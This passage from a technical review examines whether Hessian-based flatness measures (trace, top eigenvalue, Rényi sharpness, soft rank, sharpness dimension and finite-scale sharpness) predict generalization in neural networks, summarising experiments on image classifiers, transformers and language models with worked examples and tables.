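Petzka and colleagues got a different ranking of the measures from 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated most strongly with the gap, ahead of the ordinary trace, but the Fisher-Rao norm again had the weakest correlation. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) also tested relative flatness and found no significant correlation. Cheng and colleagues found that the trace and λmax of the adaptive Hessian explained the gap poorly in several settings where measures based on larger perturbations of the weights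 explained it well.

The data can also determine whether flatness is informative. The derivation of relative flatness assumes that a small change in the features doesn't change the correct label. Petzka and colleagues tested this assumption with synthetic data in two classes, drawing 100 datasets of 500 examples at each of several distances between the classes. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalization gap weakened as the classes moved closer together, and disappeared once nearby points often had different labels.

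## What the trace and the top eigenvalue leave out

Even a measure that corrects for rescaling reduces millions of eigenvalues to one number. The trace and λmax omit most of the information about how curvature is distributed across directions. The trace also loses the sign of the curvature in individual directions, and neither number describes the loss farther from the point where they are measured.

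### The shape of the spectrum

Network A from the earlier examples has one eigenvalue of 100. Suppose network D has a hundred eigenvalues of 1, and all other eigenvalues of both networks are zero. Both traces are 100, but λmax is 100 for A and 1 for D. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the loss of either network by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation of the rise is ten times as large for A.

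The trace and top eigenvalue together don't determine how curvature is spread across directions either. Suppose two networks each have a λmax of 100 and a trace of 200, but the first has a second eigenvalue of 100, while the second has a million eigenvalues of 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent removes the first network's error along its two curved directions in a single step. In the second network, the error along each of the million shallow directions takes about 700,000 steps to halve.

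Trained networks look more like the second case. Image classifiers have a bulk of eigenvalues near zero, plus roughly as many large outliers as there are classes. A language model is also a classifier, with one class per token in its vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. With batches of 1 or 64 sequences, its spectrum split into large and small eigenvalues at about rank 8,192. The large ones belonged mostly to the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each token. With batches of 1,024, the split disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, whose scaling can cancel that layer's curvature almost completely when the gradients contain little noise.

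Beyond the head, the eigenvalues followed a power law. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, the i-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(−0.96) between ranks 100,000 and 10 million. At that rate, ranks 1 million to 10 million contribute about 10% more to the trace than ranks 100,000 to 1 million. The trace therefore depends heavily on a tail that has no effect on λmax. The tail had the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's scaling, and its directions were spread over the layers in proportion to each layer's number of weights.

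The tail also matters for training. In a quadratic model, moving to the minimum along the i-th eigenvector lowers the loss by gᵢ²/(2λᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient's component along that eigenvector. At the end of training, this reduction fell only as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2) in the part of the Gauss-Newton tail that Meterez and colleagues could resolve. Each tenfold range of ranks then accounts for six to eight times as much of the removable loss as the range before it, so most of the remaining loss reduction lies in directions far flatter than the top one.

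### Negative eigenvalues

A saddle can look flat when its eigenvalues cancel in the trace, as they did for the two-weight network at (0, 0). Tahmasebi and colleagues give the example of the loss ½(x₁² − x₂²), whose Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1 at every point, so the trace is zero everywhere.

Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*, propose replacing the trace with the scalar curvature, a quantity from differential geometry. Where the gradient is zero, it equals

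tr(H)² − tr(H²),

which is −2 for this saddle. But the formula equals twice the sum of λᵢλⱼ over all pairs of eigenvalues, so it is zero whenever only one eigenvalue is nonzero. Network A would count as flat and network D would score 9,900. Cancellation can also return, since eigenvalues of 2, 2 and −1 give zero.

Pouplin and colleagues argue that a lower scalar curvature at a minimum implies a lower tr(H²), and therefore a loss more robust to disturbances. A and D are a counterexample, because A has the lower scalar curvature but a tr(H²) of 10,000, compared with 100 for D. In their experiment, the network with a scalar curvature of about 430 withstood noise better than the one with about 610, but they compared only these two networks, which is too few to establish a pattern.

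Negative eigenvalues can be too large to ignore. In the language model of Meterez and colleagues, the negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian matched the positive ones in magnitude at a batch size of 64 and outweighed them at 1,024. The eigenvectors of the negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the first layer of the feedforward blocks. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is neurons that almost never activate. Adam's running estimate of the gradient size for such a neuron shrinks toward zero, and dividing by it inflates any curvature there. If they are right, these eigenvalues partly reflect the optimizer's state.

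The operator norm gives the wrong learning-rate limit when the most negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude than the top eigenvalue. If the extreme eigenvalues are 5 and −8, the limit is 2/5 = 0.4, but the operator norm gives 2/8 = 0.25. Gradient descent moves away along the direction with eigenvalue −8 at any learning rate η > 0, because each step multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 + 8η.

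Many researchers avoid the problem by measuring the Gauss-Newton matrix G. For a network with several outputs, the earlier split of the Hessian becomes

H = G + Σ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ, averaged over the examples,

where fₖ is the network's k-th output. G has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so its operator norm is its λmax and nothing cancels within its trace. The dropped term contains the network's own curvature, weighted by how strongly the loss still depends on each output. It vanishes when a network fits its data exactly under squared loss, as the two-weight network does at (1, 1).

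Away from such a fit, G can miss the curvature entirely. At (0, 0), both slopes of the two-weight network's output are zero, so every entry of G is zero and the saddle looks flat. G and H still have the same trace in this example, and only their eigenvalues differ. The same holds for any ReLU network without normalization layers or weights shared between layers. The output of such a network is linear in each single weight until some unit switches on or off, so the term that G omits from H has only zeros on its diagonal.

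In the language model, the largest eigenvalues of the unscaled G and H agreed well at every batch size, so G is a reasonable substitute for H when estimating that model's ordinary λmax. But G would miss the extreme positive and negative eigenvalues that appeared in the preconditioned Hessian at a batch size of 1,024.

### Distance from the measured point

The trace and λmax both use derivatives at a single setting of the weights, so estimates based on them can be inaccurate for large disturbances. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), the worst disturbance of length 1 raises the loss by 1.83, while ½ρ²λmax estimates a rise of 1.00. A step of the same length in the opposite direction raises the loss by only 0.42. For random noise of matching size, σ = 0.71, the mean rise is 0.625, while the trace formula gives 0.5. At this distance, the worst-case estimate is therefore about 45% too low and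 the average estimate 20% too low.

In larger networks, the curvature can change with distance from the trained weights. *Rényi Sharpness* cites experiments by Jules and colleagues, who used random noise to move the weights of trained networks. At higher noise temperatures, the weights reached regions where the Hessian's eigenvalues were systematically larger, even though at each fixed temperature the loss fluctuated much as it would in a quadratic bowl.

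Meterez and colleagues tested how long a local approximation stays useful during training. They saved the language model after every 10% of its 3 billion training tokens. From each checkpoint, they trained for another 10% of the run on an approximate loss, with the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule, and evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss. One approximation was a quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton matrix. The other treated the network as linear in its weights but kept the exact cross-entropy. The table shows how long each approximation predicted the decrease in loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the full run, with the quadratic listed first. The maximum is 10 because training from each checkpoint lasted only 10% of the run.

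| Batch size | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 4.5 | 9.0 / 10.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.9 / 3.5 | 8.4 / 10.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 2.3 | 4.8 / 7.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 |

Early in training, the quadratic model failed within 0.3% of the run, which is about nine steps at a batch size of 1,024. Near the end, it held for at least 250 million tokens. The linearized network usually stayed accurate for longer, so part of the quadratic model's error came from the shape of the cross-entropy rather than from the network.

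The late agreement depends on the learning-rate schedule. In these runs the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, so the weights moved less and less. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights instead, the approximations tracked the true loss very poorly. A Hessian computed late in a run with a decaying learning rate describes the loss in the region the weights will still move through, but one computed early in training may be out of date within a few steps.

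### One formula for many measures

Any remedy for the lost shape or sign has to use more of the spectrum. Tahmasebi and colleagues wrote down a general class of such measures:

S = φ( ∫ ψ(½vᵀHv) dμ(v) ).

Here μ is a distribution of disturbances v, and ½vᵀHv is the predicted rise in loss. To compute S, one applies a function ψ to each rise, averages the results, and applies another function φ to the average. If φ and ψ are both the identity function and v is a random unit vector, S is the trace divided by 2d, where d is the number of weights. If v is standard Gaussian, twice the variance of the rise equals Σλᵢ², the squared Frobenius norm of H. Squared eigenvalues can't cancel, so this measure is 2 for the saddle with eigenvalues 1 and −1. It is 10,000 for network A and 100 for D.

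Tahmasebi and colleagues proved that the class is universal, meaning that a suitable choice of φ, ψ and μ reproduces any continuous function of the eigenvalues over a bounded range. The general proof uses up to d separate averages, or up to d(d + 1)/2 for functions that also depend on the eigenvectors. The theorem provides a common notation for the measures but no reason to prefer one over another. Tahmasebi and colleagues write that the best choice for a given task is often unclear in advance.

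Each measure also yields a training method. These methods avoid computing the Hessian by replacing ½vᵀHv with the actual rise in the loss at a small distance, and a step with n sampled disturbances takes n + 1 gradient computations. Frob-SAM, which penalizes the Frobenius norm, lowered that norm in a small network on MNIST, and stronger penalties lowered it further. The table gives test accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

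| Training data | SGD | SAM | Trace penalty | Frob-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.81 | 95.54 | 95.04 | 94.96 |
| 10% of the examples | 74.98 | 72.96 | 74.46 | 74.49 |
| 20% of the labels wrong | 82.78 | 85.42 | 87.20 | 87.57 |

Frob-SAM clearly helped when labels were wrong, but the trace penalty did nearly as well, so the extra information about shape and sign added little. On CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, SAM did slightly better than both.

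Another member of the class is the determinant, the product of all the eigenvalues. Rescaling doesn't change it, but it is zero at any minimum where the loss is flat in some direction. Det-SAM avoids this by sampling perturbations from a cube of fixed size, which, according to Tahmasebi and colleagues, gives the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. But rescaling can change that product. At a minimum of the two-weight network, for example, it equals the trace, which changes under rescaling.

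### Rényi sharpness

*Rényi Sharpness* argues that what matters for generalization is how unevenly the curvature is spread. It divides each eigenvalue by the trace, treats the results as probabilities, and takes their negative Rényi entropy:

−Hα = −(1/(1 − α)) log Σ (λᵢ/tr(H))^α.

The order α is a positive number other than 1, and a higher α gives the large eigenvalues more influence. For any α, network A scores 0, the highest possible value, and D scores −log 100 ≈ −4.6, so A is sharper by this measure.

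The measure applies to one layer at a time. Rescaling a layer multiplies all the eigenvalues of its Hessian by the same number, and dividing by the trace cancels that number. But the division also removes real differences in steepness. If one network's eigenvalues are all 1,000 times those of another, its loss rises 1,000 times as fast in every direction, but both networks get the same score. Because the measure ignores scale, it can't replace λmax or the trace in questions about stability or rounding.

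The researchers trained networks with different learning rates, optimizers and weight decay, and computed Kendall's rank correlation with the generalization gap.

| Network and data | Rényi, single layers | Rényi, whole network | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.45 to 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.65 |
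| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.51 to 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.54 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.79 | −0.32 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.76 |

In four of the six tasks, a lower trace went with a larger gap. Differences in weight decay may be one reason, since Granziol's experiments showed that weight decay can raise both curvature and accuracy.

The Rényi correlations are impressive but somewhat inflated, because the researchers varied α and plotted the value with the highest correlation, which can only be chosen once the generalization gaps are known. They do offer a rule for picking α from the spectrum beforehand. The rule sets α to about 0.5 if the eigenvalues that matter form separate clusters, and to about 1.5 if they form a single cluster. The best α agreed with this rule in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

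An order of 0.5 also makes the result depend more on the small eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate. Suppose a layer has one eigenvalue of 100 and 10 million eigenvalues of 0.000001. The small ones add 10 to the trace and the large one adds 100, but in Σ√λᵢ the small ones add 10,000 and the large one adds only 10. The method also takes the absolute values of negative eigenvalues. This is harmless if they are tiny, but it gives a saddle with eigenvalues 1 and −1 the same score as a bowl with both eigenvalues equal to 1.

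### Soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, start from classical statistics and arrive at a measure that ranks A and D the other way round. The soft rank of the Hessian is

tr(H(H + γI)⁻¹) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ),

where γ is the strength of the weight decay. An eigenvalue far above γ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below it adds almost nothing. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data, and not the weight decay, determine the weights. With γ = 0.0005 it is 1 for A and almost exactly 100 for D, so D is the sharper network.

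The reasoning behind it starts from a large-sample result related to Takeuchi's criterion. As the number of training examples n grows, the expected gap approaches tr(CH⁻¹)/n, where C is the covariance of the per-example gradients and H is the Hessian including weight decay. Shoham and colleagues assume that the network is calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and that its errors and its confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Under these assumptions, C equals the Hessian without weight decay, and the expected gap is approximately the soft rank divided by n. For 50,000 examples, that is 0.00002 for A and 0.002 for D.

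Rescaling hardly affects the soft rank. The two-weight network has a soft rank of almost exactly 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). As γ approaches zero, the soft rank becomes the ordinary rank, which doesn't depend on scale.

For networks that are not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by tr(C)/tr(F), where F is the Fisher matrix. This ratio compares the network's actual errors with the uncertainty in its predictions. It tends to zero on the training data of an overfitted network, but it can grow without limit on new data if the network makes confident mistakes. Its value on new data therefore can't be estimated from the training data, and the soft rank alone will underestimate the gap of an overconfident network.

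In their experiments, on two sizes of fully connected network and a convolutional one, the soft rank computed from training data correlated strongly with the gap, while the trace ratio correlated poorly. The weight decay γ varied by a factor of 100,000 across these runs. Because γ is part of the formula, stronger decay lowers the soft rank directly, and it would normally lower the gap as well. Comparing networks trained with the same γ would be a stricter test. The theory also assumes a single best weight setting and a sample large enough to pin it down. A network with more weights than examples is far from meeting these conditions.

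### Sharpness dimension

The measures so far describe a point where training has stopped. At the edge of stability the weights keep moving, and Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, measure the region they keep visiting. A gradient descent step multiplies a small difference between two weight settings by |1 − ηλᵢ| along eigenvector i. Let zᵢ be the logarithm of this factor, averaged over mini-batches and sorted from largest to smallest. A positive z means that differences grow. If j is the largest number of leading z values whose sum is not negative, the sharpness dimension is

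j + (z₁ + … + zⱼ)/|zⱼ₊₁|.

It is 0 if every z is negative, and it equals the number of weights if the sum never becomes negative.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the eigenvalues are 25, 5, 2 and 1. The factors are 1.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and their sorted logarithms are 0.405, −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693. The first three add up to 0.077, and adding the fourth makes the total negative, so the dimension is 3 + 0.077/0.693 = 3.11. If the top eigenvalue were 15, below the stability limit of 20, all four logarithms would be negative and the dimension would be 0. Negative eigenvalues also count as directions of growth, so this measure takes their sign into account.

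Tuci and colleagues proved an upper bound on the largest generalization gap anywhere in the region. Its main term is 2B√(4D log(1/δ)/n), where B is the largest possible loss, D is the sharpness dimension, δ is a small distance and n is the number of training examples. The bound is loose because an eigenvalue near zero contributes a logarithm near zero, which adds almost a full dimension. Their smallest network had 12,960 weights and was trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 training examples. If its dimension were half the number of weights, the main term at δ = 0.01 would be 2.8B, which is 2.8 times the largest possible loss.

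The sharpness dimension did better at ranking runs. Across 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size on that network, it correlated with the gap more strongly than any alternative tested, while the leading logarithm z₁ alone had a weak negative correlation. On a network with 278,800 weights, the sharpness dimension again performed best across all the runs together, but the leading measures performed about equally when only the learning rate or only the batch size varied. Its formula includes the learning rate η, which may account for some of its overall advantage.

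They also trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Over 36 AdamW runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay, ordinary sharpness (the absolute value of the largest eigenvalue) had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. Smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension correlated positively with the gap under all three optimizers tested.

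Tuci and colleagues don't explain the negative sign, but the model's confidence is a plausible cause. A model this large can nearly memorize such a small dataset. As its training predictions become certain, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss shrinks, and this is also when the gap is widest. Their theory doesn't explain the positive result under AdamW either. They computed the factors |1 − ηλᵢ| from the ordinary Hessian, but AdamW scales the update to each weight separately, so these factors don't describe its steps. They list adaptive optimizers as future work.

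The amount of computation is also a practical obstacle. Even for the network with 12,960 weights, the approximate method used 500 Lanczos runs of 100 steps each, or 50,000 Hessian-vector products on mini-batches. It also computed the spectrum at only one weight setting, although the definition calls for the largest value over the whole region.

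## Do the two measures predict generalization? Tests on trained networks

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether flatter networks generalize better. In the experiments described so far, the correlation between the Hessian trace and the generalization gap ranged from −0.76 to 0.608. The results depend a lot on which networks the researchers compared and what they varied between them.

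### What a fair test needs

A test needs many networks because a random measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four networks perfectly by generalization, but only a 1 in 3.6 million chance with ten.

The networks should also fit their training data about equally well. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained every network until its training loss fell to 0.01. If they had instead trained for a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fit the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the gap. They also left out data augmentation. Networks trained with it often couldn't reach a loss of 0.01 and consistently generalize better, so any measure that reflects the training loss would have seemed to predict generalization.

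Most studies score a measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares networks in pairs. A pair is in the right order if the sharper network also has the larger generalization gap. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, the share in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2. That is 30% for τ = 0.4 and 50% for τ = 0, which is no better than guessing.

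A high τ can still mislead if one training setting affects both the measure and the gap. For example, if deeper networks generalize better, a measure that only counts layers will look informative. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captures depth perfectly and is otherwise random would reach τ = 0.362 on their networks. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all groups and settings. The same depth-based measure scores only 0.11 on this average.

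The claim that penalizing sharpness during training helps is separate from the claim that flatter networks are better. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with weight decay, which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector. Weight decay often improves a network, but this length is an unreliable guide to which of two finished networks is better, because rescaling can change it without changing the outputs. Likewise, the success of SAM doesn't show that sharpness predicts generalization. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty's failure is also little evidence about whether the penalized quantity predicts generalization, because the penalty may make training harder or the optimizer may already keep the quantity low without it.

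### Sweeps over thousands of small networks

Jiang and colleagues varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. Using three values for each of these seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They also repeated runs and added a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. In total, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested how well over 40 measures predicted generalization.

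For the sharpness measures they highlighted, they enlarged a disturbance until the network misclassified 10% of its training examples and recorded the disturbance's size, instead of computing the trace or λmax. A network that tolerates a larger disturbance is flatter. The table shows τ for CIFAR-10, first within groups where only one setting varies and then for the whole collection.

| Disturbance | Learning rate | Batch size | Dropout | Width | Average of all seven settings | Whole collection |
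|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.716 | 0.542 | −0.359 | 0.185 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| Random | 0.705 | 0.526 | −0.076 | −0.086 | 0.360 | 0.293 |
| Worst-case, relative to each weight | 0.762 | 0.570 | 0.148 | 0.269 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| Random, relative to each weight | 0.505 | 0.490 | −0.215 | 0.195 | 0.315 | 0.365 |

The measures in the top two rows also include the length of the weight vector, but removing it made no significant difference.

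The best measure scored 0.516 when one setting varied at a time. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and this ranking scored 0.487. Many measures based on the size of the weights scored much lower. One built from the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input) scored −0.434.

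These good results may not carry over to the trace. If the loss were quadratic, fixing the mean rise in loss at r would give 1/σ² = tr(H)/(2r), and the random-disturbance measure without the weight norm would rank networks exactly as the trace does. But these disturbances are large. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so an error rate of 10% means an average loss of at least 0.069, about seven times the loss at which training stopped. Derivatives at the trained weights may be a poor guide to the loss that far away.

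*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against averaging a measure's errors over different kinds of change to the networks. A measure that ranks networks correctly under nine kinds of change and always incorrectly under a tenth has an average error of 10%, but it is wrong as a theory of generalization, and the average doesn't show where it fails.

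They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, widths, depths and amounts of training data. Each comparison was between two configurations that differed in one setting, for example a depth of 2 against a depth of 3, with ten random seeds for each. They discarded comparisons in which the generalization gaps differed by less than the noise between runs, and scored 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each measure had at least one comparison in which it ranked the two networks in the wrong order for every pair of seeds.

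Most measures correctly predicted that more training data shrinks the gap, but many were wrong in most comparisons where depth changed. A measure based on random disturbances sized relative to each weight did well when the depth rose from 3 to 4 and failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. Width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter.

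By this standard, a single failure among so many comparisons disqualifies a measure, which suits a general theory better than a practical tool. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the comparisons. Both studies also found that flatness under random disturbances does comparatively well on average. For depth on CIFAR-10, however, Jiang and colleagues found measures that worked, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none much better than a coin flip. Part of the reason may be that most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and none in the later one did.

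### Changing training to lower λmax

In 2022, Kaur and colleagues changed the training of a VGG-11 network without batch normalization in ways that lower λmax, and checked whether its accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved. In the experiments with learning rates and SAM, they used batches of either 100 or 5,000 examples and stopped training at 99% training accuracy.

| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
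| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 5,000 | Falls | No gain, sometimes a loss |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion | Falls | Unchanged |
| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalization | No consistent fall | Rises |

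The results with batches of 100 fit the idea that flatness improves accuracy, but the results with large batches contradict it. In the large-batch runs, λmax stayed close to 2/η, the stability limit for learning rate η, so a higher learning rate lowered λmax whether or not it helped accuracy.

For small batches, SGD noise could also explain the results with different learning rates. This noise grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. Accuracy rose when a higher learning rate alone increased the noise. It didn't change when the learning rate and batch size rose in proportion, which kept the noise about the same, even though λmax fell.

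These experiments show that a lower λmax is not enough to improve generalization. They can't rule out that λmax has some effect, because every change in the table also alters other properties of the network. Kaur and colleagues add that the findings may not hold for the trace.

### Transformers and fine-tuned models

The networks in these studies were small and convolutional. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues studied transformers and pretrained models, using adaptive sharpness so that layer rescaling could not distort the results. Their main measure was the largest rise in loss when each weight could change by up to a small fraction of its own size, such as 0.2%. They computed it with the raw outputs and again with the outputs divided by their spread, which removes the effect of overall confidence. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set.

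The first test used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. With normalized outputs, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or randomly skipped layers from the others, but this division did not match the differences in test error.

They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. All but one had been trained further on ImageNet, with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions were most accurate on ImageNet. On three datasets of unusual images, such as sketches, the flatter versions consistently performed worse. This may be because a high learning rate leads to a flatter solution but also moves the weights further from the pretrained ones, whose features work better on unfamiliar images.

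Another test used 50 BERT language models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all did about equally well on new examples. On one set of examples designed to expose shortcuts, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between error rate and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Many of these models had not reached a training error near zero, so the slope of the loss could have dominated their worst-case sharpness. To check this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and analysed only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation and use of mixup, which trains on blends of images, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, τ was only 0.30 for one version of the measure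 and −0.36 for the other. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within such groups, and τ was −0.68 with raw outputs.

Sharpness did follow the learning rate in these experiments. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that this accounts for some of the earlier successes in predicting generalization. Learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalized networks, weight decay all change the amount of noise in SGD, so a sweep over these four settings mostly moves the networks along a single trend, even though it may look varied.

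They also gave a reason to doubt that any single sharpness measure could work for all data. A diagonal linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. For simple data, a suitable scaling of the Hessian makes the trace proportional to Σ|βᵢ| and λmax proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. The table compares two sets of coefficients.

| Coefficients | Σ\|βᵢ\| (trace) | Largest \|βᵢ\| (λmax) | Σβᵢ² (trace, scaled by \|w\|) |
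|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The network that uses a single input is flatter by the trace but sharper by λmax. The trace is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and λmax is better when all of them matter a little. But the trace reverses its ranking under the more common scaling by the size of each weight. In an experiment with 200 such networks and data in which 90% of the inputs were irrelevant, the suitably scaled trace had a τ of about 0.8 with test loss.

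In 2025, da Silva and colleagues reported that geodesic sharpness, which also corrects for mixing in attention layers, correlates more strongly with generalization in transformers than earlier sharpness measures do, though the correlation can be negative.

### Language models with the same pre-training loss

Language models train on so much text that the gap between training loss and loss on new text is usually small. Their performance on other tasks afterwards matters more. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, asked whether flatness predicts this downstream performance among models with the same pre-training loss.

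They generated their own text so that they would know the lowest achievable loss. Some came from a random grammar, some from a hidden Markov model, which emits words according to a hidden state, and some from OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million weights to fill in missing tokens, and they trained smaller recurrent networks on the Markov text. The lowest possible loss on the OPT text is 1.865, which a model reaches when it predicts the true probability of every token.

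Models close to this minimum still differed on downstream tasks. Performance kept improving when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Models trained with an extra objective meant to harm downstream performance did worse at the same pre-training loss. In all three cases, Liu and colleagues report that a lower Hessian trace correlated strongly with better downstream performance.

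The design removes a common source of error, because differences in confidence can't explain the differences in trace if all the models predict nearly the same probabilities. Differences in the scale of the weights could still explain them. The result is also limited to generated text, since reaching the lowest possible loss on real text takes too much compute.

Results from more ordinary training point the other way, but they address different questions and so don't directly contradict Liu and colleagues. In the GPT-2 runs of Tuci and colleagues, sharper models had smaller generalization gaps, but the models were trained on a dataset small enough for them to nearly memorize. In OLMo-2, critical sharpness rose through most of pretraining, but the checkpoints had different losses. Neither result supports using the trace to choose between real language models.

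### Finite-scale sharpness

Cheng and colleagues (2026) returned to image classifiers and varied the size of the disturbance. They started from the trace and λmax of the adaptive Hessian, which describe infinitely small disturbances relative to each weight. For each they defined a finite-scale version from actual losses:

finite-scale trace = mean of [L(w + σ|w|δ) − L(w)] / σ²,

finite-scale λmax = max of [L(w + σ|w|v) + L(w − σ|w|v) − 2L(w)] / σ².

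The products |w|δ and |w|v are entry by entry. The mean is over standard Gaussian noise δ, and the maximum is over vectors v of length 1. As σ shrinks, the values approach half the adaptive trace and the adaptive λmax.

The main results use σ = 0.5. For the two-weight network at any minimum with positive weights, the finite-scale trace is then 1.125 instead of its limit of 1, and the finite-scale λmax is 2.06 instead of 2. In a large network, the same σ changes individual weights far more in the trace version than in the λmax version. The trace version typically changes a weight by half its size. In the λmax version, the vector of relative changes has length 0.5, so with a million weights, each weight typically changes by only 0.05% of its size.

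The finite-scale trace needs only forward passes. Estimating it with 50 noise samples takes about as much compute as 17 gradients, while 50 Hutchinson probes take as much as 100 gradients. The finite-scale λmax requires a search by gradient ascent, which gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

Cheng and colleagues paired each of the four sharpness measures with a measure of the network's complexity, meaning its size or effective capacity. They used four of these as well:

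- the parameter norm, which is the length of the weight vector;
- the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's mean score;
- the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root;
- the product of the layers' spectral norms.

They didn't combine the two numbers into a formula. They only assumed that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity should have the smaller gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which it has the larger gap instead. Suppose there are four networks:

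| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

B is flatter than C but more complex, so the assumption doesn't apply to this pair, which drops out. Of the other five pairs, only the pair B and D contradicts the assumption, because B is lower on both measures but has the larger gap. The contradiction rate is therefore 20%. With sharpness alone, all six pairs count and two contradict the assumption, so the rate is 33%. The contradiction rate doesn't show how many pairs dropped out, so a low value can come from a small set of easy comparisons.

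Cheng and colleagues trained about 50 networks in each setting, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. They trained the vision transformers with AdamW and the other networks with SGD. The table gives contradiction rates in percent for sharpness paired with the parameter norm. The top four rows are for CIFAR-10 and the rest are for CIFAR-100.

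| Network | Trace | Finite-scale trace | λmax | Finite-scale λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| VGG13 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| ResNet18, no batch normalization | 49.5 | 3.4 | 33.0 | 6.0 |
| VGG13, no batch normalization | 61.0 | 3.0 | 59.0 | 5.6 |
| WideResNet | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| WideResNet, no batch normalization | 51.0 | 40.0 | 54.4 | 41.4 |
| Vision transformer | 39.8 | 7.0 | 18.3 | 11.0 |
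| Vision transformer, no layer normalization | 24.5 | 39.5 | 17.9 | 20.2 |

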